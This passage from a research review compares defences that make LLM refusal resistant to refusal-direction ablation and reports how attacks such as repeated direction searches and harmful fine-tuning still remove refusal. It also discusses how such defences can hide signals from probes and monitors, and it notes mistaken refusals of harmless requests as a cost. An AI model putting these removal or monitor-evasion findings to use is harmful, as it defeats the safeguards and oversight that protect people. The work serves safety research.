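Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the average final activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Removing the refusal direction shortened this distance by 26 to 38% in the ordinary models and by 10 to 18% in the models trained on extended refusals. The researchers take this as evidence that extended refusals spread the safety signal over more dimensions.

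The distances don't explain which models keep refusing, though. After removal, the distance was 83 in the ordinary Llama model, which refused 21% of harmful requests, and 61 in the extended version, which refused 93%. If a larger distance preserved refusal, the ordinary model should have refused more often. The measure also ignores how widely the activations spread within each group, so it can't show how well a probe would separate them. The training clearly made refusal harder to remove, but the evidence that it did so by spreading the signal is weak.

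### Fail-closed alignment

Coalson and Hong force a model to build new refusal mechanisms by taking the old ones away during training. The goal is for the model to keep refusing even if some of its mechanisms fail. The training has ten rounds. In each round, the researchers search for a direction whose removal stops refusals and add it to a list. They then fine-tune the model to refuse while every direction on the list is missing from all its layers. If the columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the listed directions, the model has to refuse using only

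*h*′ = *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

The harmful part of the data pairs 5,000 prompts with refusals the model wrote before training. On 4,700 harmless prompts, a penalty keeps the model's outputs close to the original ones.

They trained five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. In an average of the published scores, adversarial prompts succeeded 28.4% of the time against the original models and 1.6% against the trained ones. The best alternative method reduced the success rate to 2.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference from 1.6%. The trained models answered more harmless requests than models produced by any alternative method, but they still answered fewer than the original models, 88.5% compared with 95.4%.

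The removal tests are more direct evidence about separability. In four of the trained models, the researchers re-estimated the refusal direction in two ways and removed it. The trained models gave harmful answers 2.5% of the time on average, compared with 75% for the originals. In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten listed directions raised the rate only from 0% to 1%. Coalson and Hong also trained a comparison model with only the latest direction missing in each round. It too learned several refusal directions, but removing them all raised its rate to 97%. Learning several directions was therefore not enough to resist removal; the model also had to be trained to refuse without the earlier ones.

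The model was trained to refuse without those directions, so the 1% result is close to what the training rewarded. Removing a newly estimated direction is a more independent test. In Llama 3 8B, removing one such direction raised harmful answers to 17%, more than removing all ten listed directions did. The training had evidently produced a refusal mechanism outside the list, and that mechanism could also be partly removed.

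Redundancy also made refusal harder to remove without reducing general accuracy. In another test, the researchers silenced the neurons most closely tied to refusal. Three of the four original models then gave harmful answers at least 85% of the time, while their general accuracy fell by less than 8%. In the trained models, reaching that rate generally lowered accuracy by about 19%. One kind of attack that the training did not cover still succeeded more than 80% of the time against Llama 3 8B.

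The geometry changed only partly as intended. In the finished Llama 3 model, the first five directions were two to three times as active on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, and no kind of adversarial prompt suppressed all of them. The last five were barely active on any prompt. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have pushed refusal into non-linear mechanisms that direction-finding methods would miss.

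### INSEP

INSEP, a method from Brugere and colleagues, trains a model to lower its separability index, so that comparing averages no longer reveals a useful refusal direction. Each training step selects the harmful and harmless prompts that the model currently separates best, estimates the refusal direction from them, and adjusts a small adapter to lower the index along that direction. Because a model could also achieve a low index by losing its ability to refuse, other terms in the loss reward it for keeping its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests.

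INSEP and six other defences were tested on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using five attacks, four of which edit the weights. The composite score multiplies safety under attack by the worst of three measures of answer quality, then by the share of general knowledge the model keeps. A score of 1 is perfect.

| | No defence | Best other defence | INSEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the five attacks | 0.469 | 0.563 | 0.799 |
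| Most damaging attack on each model | 0.170 | 0.403 | 0.741 |

The average harmfulness of answers under attack fell from 0.50 to 0.08. The main drawback was mistaken refusals, which reached 22% on one model, Phi-4, in a test of harmless requests that look risky.

An experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B indicates that lowering separability caused much of the resistance. When only the separability term was dropped from training, the composite score fell from 0.88 to 0.71, and harmfulness after removal of the refusal direction rose from 0.05 to 0.38. This experiment is the best direct evidence for the trade-off because it changes how separable refusal is and then measures how easily someone can remove it.

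In Llama 3.2 1B, INSEP made the harmful and harmless averages nearly coincide, reducing the squared distance between them from 5.06 to 0.05. INSEP resisted removal less well when Brugere and colleagues let the attacker search more widely for a direction. Worst-case harmfulness was then 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training a version of INSEP against the wider search lowered the 0.33 to 0.13. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses optimisation to find a new direction in the defended model, the kind of search that was most successful against fail-closed alignment in Llama 3 8B.

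### What happened to the probes

If making refusal harder to remove also makes it harder to read, probes should work less well on the defended models. Only Brugere and colleagues tested this directly, and only at one layer of Llama 3.2 1B. Comparing averages no longer separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the best linear classifier still did, and classifiers that can use curved boundaries kept an AUC of 95% or more.

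A monitor for harmful prompts would therefore probably still work on an INSEP model if its builders did not rely on averages. But these classifiers predict whether a prompt is harmful, not whether the model will refuse it. Removing the best linear classifier's direction from the INSEP models barely affected refusal, and harmfulness was only 0.04. The signal that the classifier read was evidently not the one that controlled refusal, and the study did not find out what did. Researchers who wanted to explain or predict the model's refusals would lack their usual starting point.

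The evidence from the other two methods is indirect. Coalson and Hong report that, in three of their models, seven or eight of the ten directions were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. So the directions still carry some information about whether a prompt is harmful, but averages can differ significantly even when a classifier would make many errors. For extended refusals, the only evidence is the distances between averages. In both cases the loss of interpretability is inferred from the geometry, and nobody has measured it with a probe or a monitor.

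Decoy Direction Optimization protects refusal from removal but also makes it harder to study. Muhamed and colleagues edit a few neurons so that harmful prompts produce a strong, irrelevant signal perpendicular to the refusal direction. Estimating the refusal direction from average activations then mostly picks up this decoy. In Llama 3 8B, the edit cut the success rate of the standard removal method from 85% to 2%. In parts of three other defended models, the estimated direction was almost perpendicular to the real one, so an outside researcher using the standard estimate would study the wrong feature.

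The developer has an advantage because the decoy method starts by estimating the real direction in the original model. A developer who kept that estimate might still be able to use it to monitor the released model, although Muhamed and colleagues did not test this. Hiding a direction could therefore leave it readable to the developer but not to attackers or independent researchers.

### When the trade-off binds and when redundancy may ease it

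How much redundancy costs depends on what the reader wants to do. Suppose a model has five refusal mechanisms, any one of which is enough to make it refuse, and a search finds each of them with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. A monitor needs only one, so it has a signal to read with probability

1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999

Someone who wants to remove refusal has to find all five, which happens with probability

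0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

In this example, redundancy makes refusal harder to remove but has little effect on monitoring. However, a developer who wants to stop the model from refusing a harmless request may also have to change all five mechanisms. Nguyen and colleagues described this conflict between distributing refusal and correcting it locally.

The trade-off is strongest when a behaviour depends on one direction that is easy to estimate and has little effect on anything else, as refusal does in many released chat models. The researcher and the attacker then use the same estimate, so any improvement the developer makes to it helps both. The trade-off is weaker for a hosted model, because outsiders cannot edit its activations or weights.

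Redundancy could ease the trade-off if at least one mechanism stays readable and removing all of them seriously damages the model. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that a signal can stay readable as it spreads. During fine-tuning, they fit linear classifiers to find the neurons that best distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, silence those neurons, and train the model to refuse without them. They regularly refit the classifiers to find the neurons that now best distinguish the prompts. The method depends on the signal staying readable as it spreads, and they report that attacks on three models almost never succeeded. However, the classifiers detect whether a prompt is harmful, and INSEP's results show that this information can be readable without controlling refusal.

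Real searches are also less restricted than the one in the example, because an attacker can remove one direction, examine the altered model and search again. Under these repeated searches, the decoy defence in Llama 3 8B failed up to 65% of the time, and the best of the trained defences that Muhamed and colleagues tested failed 58% of the time. The attacks also reduced the quality of the models' conversation. The decoy-defended model fell to 5.8 on a 10-point scale, compared with 7.9 for the original model before any attack. Redundancy made refusal harder to remove from these models but did not prevent its removal.

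These defences do not protect refusal from someone willing to retrain the model, since retraining does not require finding a direction. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama 3.2 1B's answers scored 0.72 for harmfulness with INSEP and 0.73 without it, and the other defences did about as badly. Roland and colleagues found with GRAM that leaving a dangerous skill out of the released weights holds up better against retraining.
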